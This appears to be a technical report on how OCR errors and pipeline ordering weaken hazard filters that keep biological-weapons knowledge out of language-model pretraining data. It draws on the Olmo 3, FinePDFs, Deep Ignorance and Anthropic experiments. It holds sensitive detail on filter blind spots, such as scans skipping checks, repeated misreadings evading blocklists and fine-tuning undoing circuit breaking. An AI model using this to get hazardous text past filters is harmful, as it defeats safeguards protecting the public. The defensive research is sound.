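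A vision-language model relies much more on context. Where the print is faint, it writes whatever is likely to come next, which is usually a real word in a grammatical sentence. If a recipe says to bake the bread for 40 minutes and the 4 is smudged, the model may write "30 minutes", and nothing in the text will look odd. The check for stray spaces that Soldaini and Lo used on peS2o would also miss the error.

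The model may also correct or add to the text on the page. Rangapur and colleagues check the transcriptions they use as training data against a long list of rules, including checks for printed typos that a model has corrected and plausible footer numbers that it has made up. In old books, models tend to replace obsolete letters with modern ones. This is usually desirable in training text, but it is an error for a historian who needs the text as printed.

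The contrast between old and new OCR is one of degree. Kumaresan and colleagues used Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, on 625,048 pages and found that it often turned one real Tamil word into another. They tried to separate damaged passages from clean ones with a word list, but it did not work. Even severe damage can get past an automatic check. In one passage, 236 of the 242 consonants were the same letter. A language model still scored a question and answer based on that passage at 0.97, because the answer accurately copied the only readable part.

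The text layer of a born-digital file provides an independent check on its transcription. Rangapur and colleagues compare the two and send the transcription for correction if the words do not match. A scan has no reliable text layer, so they send every scanned page to a larger model for correction. Fluent errors are therefore hardest to find on scanned pages, where faint or damaged print also makes them most likely.

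### How accurate OCR is now

Accuracy figures for OCR vary widely, partly because benchmarks count different things. FineBooks, a collaboration between Hugging Face and EleutherAI, measures accuracy by character. It tests models on 2,165 pages from six natural-history books of the 18th and 19th centuries, in English, German, French and Latin, which experts had transcribed by hand for an earlier European project. *FineBooks*, the project's announcement by Majstorovic and van Strien, reports results for 14 openly licensed models. The best, dots.mocr, reached a reading accuracy of 97.6%, and several others came close. This measure treats obsolete letters such as the long s as equal to their modern forms.

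If the remaining 2.4% is the character error rate, a page of 3,000 characters has 72 errors on average, though a loop or an invented paragraph on one page can add hundreds. The uncertainty ranges are also wide because there are only six books. Majstorovic and van Strien conclude that current models are generally good enough to improve large training corpora, but not for scholarly editions. Their benchmark leaves out handwriting, newspapers and Fraktur, a German blackletter type.

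olmOCR-bench, the Allen Institute's benchmark, uses 7,010 pass-or-fail tests on 1,403 pages. A test may require that a certain phrase appears exactly, that one sentence comes before another, or that a formula displays the same symbols as the original. The next table compares olmOCR 2 with the best published results that Rangapur and colleagues collected a year later.

| Type of page | olmOCR 2, October 2025 | Best result, autumn 2026 |
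|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in arXiv papers | 83.0% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics in old scans | 82.3% | 91.3% |
| Other old scans | 47.7% | 58.2% |
| Several columns | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Long passages in tiny type | 81.9% | 93.7% |

The scores for old scans are the share of tests passed, and a single wrong letter can fail a whole test, so a low score does not mean that half the characters are wrong. dots.mocr passes only 48.2% of these tests but got 97.6% on FineBooks, which uses different pages and a different unit of measurement. If each character had an independent 97.6% chance of being right, a 30-character phrase would come out perfect only 48% of the time, though the match with the model's actual score is a coincidence. The pass rate may be the more relevant figure for a search that depends on exact phrases.

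The mathematics tests check formulas, while the tests on ordinary text check words and their order, so the difference between 82.3% and 47.7% does not show that old mathematics is easier to read than old prose.

The overall score on olmOCR-bench can also mislead. One category rewards a model for leaving out headers and footers. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, who built a rival model, point out in *LightOnOCR* (2026) that an empty output can get full marks in that category. Rangapur and colleagues found that higher-resolution page images alone can add two or three points to the overall score, which is as large as the gap between many of the leading models.

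These tables provide less evidence about scientific papers than they appear to. The arXiv category tests only formulas, and LaTeX source is often available for arXiv papers. No category is specific to scanned biology papers. The multi-column result is perhaps the most relevant, since many journals print in two columns, and the best score there rose by only about two points in a year. FineBooks is closer in subject, but a natural-history book from the 1800s has little of the notation in a laboratory protocol from the 1980s.

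A high average score can also hide the errors that matter most in a protocol. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ParseBench-2* that one wrong digit barely changes the similarity score of a long page. Their benchmark therefore deducts at least 10 of 100 points from an otherwise perfect page for a single critical error, such as a changed number. The best of the 44 systems they tested scored 90.1 overall. The benchmark's 4,317 pages come largely from business and government documents, so that system could score higher or lower on scientific papers.

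## Whether hazard filters run before or after extraction

Extraction errors can cause a hazard filter to make mistakes only if it runs on extracted text. A developer could instead filter earlier, using a file's web address or its text layer, or later, when deciding how much of each source to train on. The best-documented hazard filter ran on text that others had already extracted. The published pipelines for Olmo 3's PDFs and for FinePDFs do not include a hazard filter, and the companies behind the most capable models have disclosed very little about the stage at which their filters run.

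### Points where a filter can act

Before opening a file, a developer knows its web address, size and type. Rules based on these take almost no compute and can reject a file before it is downloaded. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes a family of Turkish language models for legal text, includes address rules as a safety filter on web data. Such rules work best against sites devoted to one kind of unwanted material. They are much less useful for scientific papers, because a university repository stores hazardous and harmless papers under the same domain and often identifies them in the address only by a serial number. A developer who knows nothing else about the papers can only block the whole repository or let all of it through.

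The text layer is available next, before any OCR. Parsing it is quick enough that a developer could search every text layer for blocklist terms and send only the files without matches to OCR. But a scan may have no text layer. Even if it has one, the developer may then transcribe the page images and train on the transcription, which can differ from the text that was filtered. In the Tamil textbook whose text layer had no Tamil letters, a search for Tamil words would have found nothing, although a good transcription would contain them.

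Filtering before OCR also saves fairly little money. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of pretraining documents with the stricter version of their filter. If a text-layer filter removed the same share of pages, it would cut the OCR bill by the same percentage. At the lowest price in van Strien's 2026 test, a billion pages cost less than $100,000 to transcribe, so the saving would be under $8,500. At RolmOCR's price, it would be about $43,000.

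A filter that runs after extraction can work on the whole document, whether it was scanned or created as a computer file. However, the developer pays to extract some documents that the filter then removes, and any extraction errors remain in the text it checks. Some OCR models also output a confidence score for each page. Beam's developers discarded documents with an average score below 0.8, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A rule like this probably removes some of the text that a hazard filter is most likely to misjudge, but because it uses an average, a 200-page document with one unreadable page would still pass.

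Running the hazard filter after cleaning and deduplication leaves fewer documents to check. Removing exact duplicates first does not make the filter less accurate, since identical copies would get the same result. Cleaning first might make it less accurate, because cleaning can delete clues such as a journal's name at the top of each page, a reference list or a table.

The last opportunity to reduce hazardous text comes when the developer mixes the sources and decides how much to take from each labelled group, such as "biology papers". For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, in addition to filtering, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Halving a dataset takes almost no effort, but it discards harmless papers at the same rate as hazardous ones and leaves about half of the hazardous text in place. Because it does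 not depend on the wording of any document, it reduces exposure to badly extracted papers as much as to clean ones, provided that the label comes from the source and not from a classifier run on the damaged text.

Mixing can also increase a model's exposure to hazardous documents that a filter misses, because developers repeat the groups of text they favour. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their highest-quality web text up to seven times, and Beam's developers trained on their science and engineering text 2.11 times on average.

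### Olmo 3's order of steps

The developers of Olmo 3 started with 238 million PDFs and finished with 108 million. (The collection they released is slightly smaller, at about 101 million.)

| Step | What the step works on | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Academic sites and paper repositories | 238 million |
| Early checks, then extraction | Text layer, then page images | 160 million |
| Near-duplicate removal | Extracted text | 156 million |
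| Personal-data filter | Beginning of each document | 148 million |
| Rules on language, tables and numbers | Extracted text | 108 million |

The early checks applied to files that contained born-digital text. A language detector kept only the English files, and a second rule dropped any file in which spam or search-engine keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words. olmOCR then transcribed the pages. When it failed on a page, the program pdftotext copied the text layer instead, but the developers excluded any document that needed this for more than one page in 250. A single failed page therefore excluded any document shorter than 250 pages.

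These steps together removed 78 million files, the largest loss in the pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues report only this total, so the losses from language, spam and failed extraction cannot be separated.

Scans without born-digital text skipped both early checks and went straight to OCR. This was reasonable for the developers' purpose, since the checks were there to save GPU time on unwanted files and skipping one would at worst waste a transcription. A later rule removed non-English documents that the first language check had missed, and it could catch foreign-language scans because they had text by then.

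The developers don't describe a second search for spam keywords in the PDFs. They also applied the later steps to scans, but to detect other things, such as personal data or a high proportion of numbers. Spam is rarely scanned from paper, so this gap probably did little harm.

A hazard blocklist in the same position, by contrast, could miss hazardous papers, because old laboratory papers are often scans. If the developers had run one only on text layers, before OCR, every scan without a text layer would have entered the corpus unchecked. About 10% of the complete PDFs in Hugging Face's labelled sample needed OCR. At that rate, about 24 million of Olmo 3's 238 million files would have skipped the filter, though this is a rough estimate because the two crawls differ. Scans with a text layer from earlier OCR may have counted as born-digital, in which case the filter would have searched the earlier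 text, including its errors.

Ettinger and colleagues list no hazard filter among their steps for PDFs. The closest step is the personal-data filter, which used two of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models to classify the beginning of each document. This shows that a non-profit laboratory could afford to run language models over part of each of 156 million documents.

Its central rule would not work for hazards, however. The developers kept personal details in documents meant for the public, such as authors' names and employers in a conference paper, and removed documents such as bank statements. A paper that describes a hazardous method is also meant for the public, so a hazard filter has to judge a document's contents as well as its type.

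### FinePDFs' order of steps

Hugging Face ran all its content checks after extraction, so scans and born-digital files went through the same checks. After Docling or RolmOCR extracted the text, the team removed page numbers, repeated headers and footers, and spurious text that RolmOCR had generated for blank pages. It then identified each document's language, removed exact duplicates, applied its classifiers and removed near-duplicates. The only personal data it removed was email and IP addresses.

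Exact deduplication ran before the classifiers partly to save compute. It takes little compute itself and removed about half of the dataset, which roughly halved the classifiers' work. A hazard classifier run at the same point would also have about half as much text to process.

The team ran the classifiers before near-duplicate removal, hoping to keep more documents. Near-duplicate removal keeps one copy from each group of similar documents. If that copy then failed a quality check, the document would disappear from the corpus even though a better copy had existed.

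Running a hazard filter before deduplication has a drawback. Suppose the corpus contains a clean copy and a badly scanned copy of one hazardous paper. The filter removes the clean copy and misses the damaged one. Deduplication then keeps the damaged copy because its near-duplicate is gone. Deduplicating first helps only if the program happens to keep the clean copy.

The program may not match the two copies anyway. The usual method, MinHash, estimates what fraction of the distinct short runs of words in two documents appear in both. If it uses runs of five words, and 5% of the words in the scanned copy are wrong, in random places, about 77% of that copy's runs are intact (0.95⁵). About 63% of the distinct runs then appear in both copies.

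MinHash converts each document into groups of numbers, and two documents match if all the numbers in at least one group agree. With 14 groups of eight, the setting Hugging Face used before FinePDFs, the chance of a match at similarity *s* is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. In this example, one wrong word in every twenty lowers the similarity to 63%, so the chance of detecting the duplicate is about 30%. The 32 groups of ten used for FinePDFs would give about 27%.

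The classifiers in FinePDFs do not screen for hazards. In the main version, a classifier removes spam from the English part, mostly files presented as free books that contain little but keywords. In a test, it removed 13.8% of documents. Its lowest grade also covers completely garbled text, so this step should remove some of the worst OCR output. A smaller version, FinePDFs-Edu, keeps the top 10% of documents in each language by their value for teaching schoolchildren. Advanced material scores lower under the grading instructions, so this version probably contains fewer laboratory methods as a side effect.

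Quality checks can also leave a lot of damaged text in place. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), which describes a corpus of scientific books and papers, removes duplicates and then drops documents in which OCR errors have garbled more than 50% of the characters. A document with 40% garbled characters would pass, and a later hazard filter would have to process the garbled text.

Anyone who trains on FinePDFs and wants hazardous text removed has to add a filter. The simplest option is to run it on the published text, and the results then depend on how Hugging Face extracted that text, including which tool it used for each file.

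### What developers disclose

The order of steps is clearest for *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues took their main training text from a deduplicated version of DCLM, a ready-made web corpus. Their hazard filter therefore ran after extraction, cleaning and deduplication, which they had not designed with hazards in mind.

They filtered the annealing data separately. The stricter filter used only the blocklist there and removed 9.36% of the documents. The milder filter was the same except in annealing, where it also used the classifier and removed 4.96%. Setting a filter for each training stage could be useful for PDFs, whose share of Olmo 3's tokens ranged from 5% in midtraining to 34% in long-context training.

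In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining dataset for harmfulness, then removed the documents above a threshold. Their most accurate classifier, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. Both scores come from documents that a language model wrote for the test, which would not have had OCR errors.

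Chen and colleagues do not mention PDFs, OCR or extraction. Their filter is a text classifier, which needs text as input, so it must have run after extraction for any PDFs in the dataset. It is not public whether the dataset contained scans or how well any scans were transcribed.

OpenAI has disclosed even less. Its August 2025 model card for the open-weight *gpt-oss* models covers the filters reused from GPT-4o in one sentence, and the description of the training data does not mention PDFs or the order of filtering and extraction. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so any scanned text used to tune those filters would have come from older extraction tools.

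Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that companies avoid revealing details of their pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. The copyright risks could make them especially reluctant to discuss journal articles, since publishers own many of them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how Beam's developers processed PDFs, which make up a large fraction of their corpus. Before OCR, they dropped files that were many thousands of pages long. They transcribed the rest, removed blank and repetitive pages, and discarded any document with more than two failed pages. They detected blank pages from the page images, not the OCR output. Their safety filtering did not cover weapons, and the developers do not specify whether it ran before or after OCR.

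Anthropic's more recent *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods used to clean and filter the training data. Its section on training data does not explain what the classification was for, and does not mention hazard filters, PDFs, OCR or the order of the steps. Anthropic may still have used a hazard filter for these models.

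Developers also filter for other hazards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Much hacking material is probably on web pages or in code repositories, so PDF extraction should matter less for it than for biology.

The large companies most likely run their filters on extracted text, since the published designs all need text as input. It is unclear from the available disclosures whether scans go through the same filter as other documents, or whether the filter runs before or after the steps that clean and repair the text.

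### Why a verdict can expire

A filter's result applies only to the text it checked. When a developer extracts the same PDF again with a better tool, the new text is unfiltered.

Suppose "kombucha culture" is on a blocklist, but old OCR has turned the phrase into "kornbucha cuiture" throughout a scanned paper. The filter finds no match, and the developer records the file as acceptable. Later, the developer extracts the text again with a newer OCR model, which transcribes the phrase correctly. If the earlier approval applies to the file rather than to the extracted text, the paper goes into the next corpus without another check.

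A decision to remove a file is more likely to hold after a better transcription than a decision to keep it. If a filter found hazardous instructions in a poor transcription, they are probably on the page, and a better transcription will contain them too, unless the OCR model invented the passage. If the filter found nothing but much of the text was unreadable, that is only weak evidence that the file contains nothing hazardous.

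OCR is now cheaper and more accurate, which gives developers good reasons to extract text from old files again. Olmo 3's PDF text came from early versions of olmOCR, and the Allen Institute has since released olmOCR 2. If Hugging Face published a new extraction of FinePDFs, developers who had filtered the old one would need to run their filters again because the text would have changed.

Repairing text after the filter has run causes the same problem, even without a new extraction. *Mecellem Models* used a language model to reconstruct passages that OCR had scattered across the page. This improves the training data, but if a hazard filter had run before the reconstruction, the restored words would have gone into training unchecked. The filter therefore needs to run after every step that changes the words.

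Running the filter again takes much less computation than OCR. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and their whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or about 2,880 GPU-hours, for some 410 million documents. At the speed Hugging Face measured, RolmOCR would transcribe only about 54 million pages in the same number of GPU-hours, so a developer with enough computing power to extract a large collection again almost certainly has enough to filter it again.

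## What filtering experiments show about scientific papers

In published experiments, models trained on filtered text learn much less about the removed subject, and further training restores the knowledge only slowly. However, most of the text in these experiments was clean. In the most detailed one, *Deep Ignorance*, PDFs probably supplied less than 1% of the training tokens, compared with 13.6% in Olmo 3's main training stage.

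### The design of Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, changing only the filtering. They repeated a little of the filtered models' training text to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. They chose a training length that brought the unfiltered model just above 50% on WMDP-Bio, so these were weak models even by 2025 standards.

The strong filter used only the blocklist in both stages, and the weak filter added the classifier in annealing. The team replaced the documents the weak filter removed from the annealing data with flagged documents the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, so a drop in biology scores was less likely to come from training on less science.

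To make guessing harder, the researchers tested the models on two versions of WMDP-Bio. One was the multiple-choice subset of 868 questions described earlier. The other was a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, which never presented the answer options together. Instead, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, with a correction for length. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

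### Results on proxy and general knowledge

The table gives scores in per cent for the four combinations of filters. The last column averages MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
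| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 57.37 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 56.22 |

All four filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and filtering removed between a third and a half of that lead. Some of the remaining lead may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

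General knowledge declined little, with MMLU falling by 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weak one. The weak filter's high average comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. That gain has no obvious connection to removing biology papers, so differences of a point or two between the rows could easily be chance.

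O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that a filter could discard about a tenth of the data with so little loss in model performance. They concluded that developers should usually worry more about filtering too little than too much.

### Attempts to restore the knowledge

The team then tried to teach the models what the filters had removed by fine-tuning each one on the 24,453 proxy papers released with WMDP-Bio. They made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still performed noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.

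For comparison, the experiments included circuit breaking, which alters a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid it. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid it, though that had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a high barrier, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

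The filtered models could still use information in their prompts. When the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A model with a search tool could therefore use a paper that the filter had kept out of its training data.

In another experiment, the team added proxy papers with deliberate errors to the annealing data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the models exploit quirks of the test.

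### How little of the text came from PDFs

The main stage used the web corpus DCLM, which contained essentially no PDF text because its text comes from the HTML of pages in Common Crawl. This was normal for web corpora at the time. Hugging Face turned to PDFs only after its own corpora had effectively used up Common Crawl's HTML.

Half of the annealing data also came from DCLM. Most of the rest was question-and-answer text, Wikipedia and peS2o, the collection of papers and abstracts described earlier. peS2o was the only source with text extracted from PDFs. It supplied 11.45 billion tokens in 31,128,154 documents, an average of 368 tokens per document. That is a typical length for an abstract, while a full paper is many times longer.

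The contents of peS2o's second version, as published by Soldaini and Lo, support this explanation.

| Part of peS2o | Documents | Words | Words per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | 30.68 million | 5.94 billion | 194 |
| Full papers | 8.29 million | 36.34 billion | 4,382 |
| Whole collection | 38.97 million | 42.29 billion | 1,085 |

A random sample of the whole collection would average 1,085 words, or roughly 1,500 tokens. The annealing documents averaged about a quarter of that length, so the great majority must have been abstracts. Both randomly chosen peS2o documents in O'Brien and colleagues' appendix are also abstracts.

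The peS2o part of the annealing data probably included some full papers. It has about 450,000 more documents than peS2o version 2 has abstracts. If it contained every abstract once plus 450,000 full papers of average length, it would have 7.9 billion words, or 1.45 tokens per word, an ordinary ratio for technical English. If all the documents were abstracts, the ratio would be about 1.9, which is rather high.

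By this reconstruction, full papers made up 1.4% of the peS2o documents but about a quarter of the tokens. Those 2.9 billion tokens were 0.5% of the 550 billion each model trained on. These estimates are based on the assumption that the team used version 2 of peS2o and did not repeat documents. O'Brien and colleagues have published the unfiltered annealing data, so readers can check the estimates.

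Even these full papers were easy cases, because peS2o contains no papers from before 1970 and no tables or figures. Soldaini and Lo also dropped sections whose words were too rare on average, based on a large list of word frequencies. This rule should catch badly garbled text.

The labelled papers used to build and test the filters were much longer than most of the documents the filters had to sort. The fine-tuning figures imply that the proxy papers averaged about 6,200 tokens, 17 times the average for peS2o documents in the annealing data. An abstract is less likely than a full paper to contain two blocklist terms, so the blocklist's 98% recall may not apply to abstracts. Length helps with full papers, but the experiment included too few of them to show how well the filters handled their extracted text.

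### Harmless documents the filters removed

Most documents removed from the annealing data came from peS2o and DCLM. O'Brien and colleagues read a small random sample from each source. Those from peS2o were commonly about biomedicine, public health or virology, which are the right topics for a biological hazard filter to flag for review. But the two printed examples are ordinary medical research: a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, and a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients. Neither abstract describes how to do anything dangerous.

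Filtering errors in the other sources are more obvious. The weak filter removed a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. It also removed a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and some English-to-French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that the classifier misjudged the French text because it was trained only on English. If so, unfamiliar text can cause false alarms as well as misses, and badly extracted text might do the same.

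The sample was too small to give a rate, but another version of the filter allows a rough estimate. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data from which they removed flagged documents only if a classifier scored them above 0.5. This filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine blocklisted documents as more likely than not to be hazardous. In the annealing data, which had a larger share of science, the proportion was about one in five.

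These figures depend on the classifier being right, and a developer worried about missing hazardous text may accept the loss. But the loss falls mostly on medicine and biology, and general tests such as LAMBADA are unlikely to detect it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards good text. Removing a long paper can discard more of it than removing an abstract.

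### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered pretraining data for harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting it, ranging from a search for the names of dangerous items to a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method counted a document as harmful if a model specialised in weapons text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did.

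Anthropic then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on harmful questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The margin over random guessing therefore fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% relative reduction that Anthropic reports. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter produced a 46% reduction on the full WMDP-Bio test. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the models and subjects differed.

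The filter did not significantly lower scores on tests of prose, code, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some filtering thresholds and falling at others. But the unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a more capable model.

The prompted Claude had scored highest on the synthetic test documents, so Chen and colleagues tried using it as a second check on what their smaller classifier had flagged. With this combination, the trained model's score on harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. Text from old scans probably differs even more, so a high score on clean synthetic documents is poor evidence that a classifier can handle scanned text.

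Their post does not break down the training data or the removed documents by type, so it does not show how many were scientific papers.

### Newer experiments, including one with PDF text

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models on papers converted from PDF. They compared ordinary filtering with a method that stores specialist knowledge in removable parts of a model. The specialist subjects were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any production model, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

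For models with 800 million parameters, each subject had about 40 million tokens of text. Except for the Lisp code, this text came from papers that the team had converted from PDF. The team also added general papers, converted in the same way, to the part of the corpus used to train every model. Otherwise, a filtered model might have done badly on virology papers only because it had never been trained on text with the layout of a converted paper.

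Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text. At larger sizes, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on other subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that *Shaping capabilities* found a similar trend up to 1.8 billion parameters. These results are encouraging for developers of large models, but the largest model tested is still small by commercial standards.

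However, Roland and colleagues labelled each paper by the collection it came from rather than by its converted text, so everything in the virology collection counted as virology, no matter how badly it had been converted. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a filter finds every paper, but it didn't test how many a real filter would find.

In another experiment, only half of the data had labels, so the unlabelled specialist papers stayed in the training data as if they were general text. On the subjects that filtering was supposed to remove, the filtered models then predicted text as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training.

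This does not mean they had 85% of the knowledge, because general text also teaches much of what is needed to predict a paper. In the team's smaller experiment with children's stories, the corresponding figure was 78% even when every story on the removed topic was filtered out. Still, the result suggests that a filter that misses half of the relevant papers does little to stop a model from learning their content. Misses caused by poor extraction would also be less evenly spread, with a concentration in old scans.

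Glarou and Jaggi tested whether developers could improve on filtering by also training the model to get worse at the unwanted subject. To match an unfiltered model's predictions, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on PubMed text as a model that relied on filtering alone. This training might partly compensate for papers the filter misses, but they don't report a test with damaged text in their abstract.

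### How far the results apply to PDF corpora

The experiments give good reason to expect filtering to work on scientific prose. In *Deep Ignorance*, more of the documents removed from the annealing data came from peS2o than from any other source, and the filtered models lost much of their proxy knowledge. Abstracts use the same technical vocabulary as full papers, but a cleanly extracted paper contains many more of these terms, so the blocklist should flag it at least as readily as an abstract.

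The filters' performance on noisy full text has not been measured. O'Brien and colleagues did not check their filters' accuracy on the training data, since labelling enough documents would have been very hard. Instead, they inferred from the fall in WMDP-Bio scores that recall was high enough. That inference is reasonable for a corpus of web pages and abstracts, but it would not hold for one with as much PDF text as Olmo 3's, because the filter could miss papers with garbled text of a kind that the *Deep Ignorance* corpus did not contain.

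Such misses might matter little if they were rare. In the fine-tuning test, two passes through more than 24,000 clean proxy papers did not fully restore the filtered models' knowledge. A few hundred damaged papers scattered through a very large corpus would probably teach a model much less. But the results with half the labels missing suggest that the outcome would be quite different if the filter missed a large share of the relevant papers.

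*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but notes that researchers do not yet know how to reliably identify what to filter at scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks how to extend data curation to more languages, more types of data and larger corpora. It also cites research that found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Developers often do not report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell whether a disappointing result came from a weak filter, text the filter could not read, or knowledge the model learned elsewhere.

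## How recognition errors affect keyword blocklists

A blocklist finds a term only if the extracted text spells it as the list does. The filter is less likely to miss long papers, because they usually repeat their main terms and it needs only two intact matches. The risk is much higher for short documents and for those in which the OCR software misreads a term the same way every time. No one has published a test of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist on OCR text, so the estimates below combine arithmetic with error rates from other scanned collections.

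### How the blocklist was built and scored

A language model picked the list's 6,178 terms from the proxy papers, with instructions to skip words that had become common during the COVID-19 pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in proxy papers, a threshold they chose by trying several values on a validation set.

Their appendix lists a random sample of 100 terms, many of them from ordinary immunology. The sample includes short codes such as "s100a8", a human protein, and long phrases such as "antibody-dependent cellular cytotoxicity". Some terms contain Greek letters, hyphens or slashes, as in "interleukin 1β" and "c-type lectin".

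The blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28% in a test on about 22,700 documents. It missed about 190 of the 9,782 documents that contained proxy knowledge and flagged slightly more than half of the 12,884 harmless ones. Three-quarters of the proxy documents were lectures, exams and articles that a language model had written from the original papers. This generated text has no OCR errors, so the 98% recall is best treated as an upper limit for scanned papers.

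The filter flags a document with "two or more" terms, but O'Brien and colleagues do not specify whether one term used twice is enough. Developers who reuse the filter can check its public code. The calculations below count every occurrence unless otherwise noted.

### The effect of random errors

Suppose OCR gets each character wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. A term of *L* characters then survives intact with probability (1 − *e*)ᴸ. The best result on FineBooks' old natural-history pages implies an error rate of 2.4%. At that rate, "alcohol fermentation", which has 20 characters, survives with probability 0.976²⁰, or about 0.62. A six-character term survives 86% of the time and a 40-character term 38%.

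The filter misses a document if fewer than two occurrences survive. If each of *n* occurrences survives with probability *p*, the chance of a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For three occurrences and *p* = 0.62, the chance that none survives is about 6% and the chance that only one does is about 27%, for a total of 33%. The table gives the chance of a miss in other cases, all with a 20-character term.

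| Occurrences in the document | 1% of characters wrong | 2.4% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 62% | 87% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 33% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 7.6% | 41% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.12% | 7.8% |

Under this model, recognition errors matter most for documents that are short or mention the subject only in passing. A one-page scanned note with three matches is at real risk of being missed, while a full paper with dozens is almost certain to be flagged unless the scan is very poor.

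A filter that required two different terms would miss more documents than one that required any two matches, including repeats of the same term. Suppose a document contains two 20-character terms, three times each, and 2.4% of its characters are wrong. The filter that accepts repeats misses it about 3% of the time. The filter that requires different terms misses it 11% of the time, because at least one copy of each term has to be free of errors.

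### How real errors differ from random ones

Real OCR errors tend to repeat, because software that misreads a letter in one typeface usually makes the same mistake each time. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) reports that the most common single error in its tests was reading a capital I as the digit 1, a lower-case l or a vertical bar. Another term in O'Brien and colleagues' sample, "hla class i", ends in a Roman numeral I. If the software reads that numeral as an l throughout a paper, the blocklist will miss every occurrence of the term.

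Repeated errors remove most of the advantage a blocklist has in catching long documents. With ten occurrences and independent errors, the chance of a miss was 0.12%. If the ten copies are either all damaged or all intact, it is 38%, the chance that a given copy is damaged. Real documents will fall somewhere between these extremes. A document that uses several different terms is less likely to be missed than one that repeats a single term, since one misreading is less likely to affect them all.

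Errors also cluster on bad pages and in bad volumes. *Enriching Historical Records* (2025) found that errors were spread evenly over the words in some scanned volumes and concentrated in specific words in others. Suppose that nine-tenths of a collection is perfect and that 24% of the characters in the remaining tenth are wrong. The average is still 2.4%, but the filter misses nearly all of the bad tenth and none of the rest. Compared with errors spread evenly across documents, the miss rate for documents with three occurrences falls from 33% to 10%, while for documents with ten it rises from 0.12% to 10%. A collection with a low average error rate can therefore contain a group of long papers that the filter misses almost entirely.

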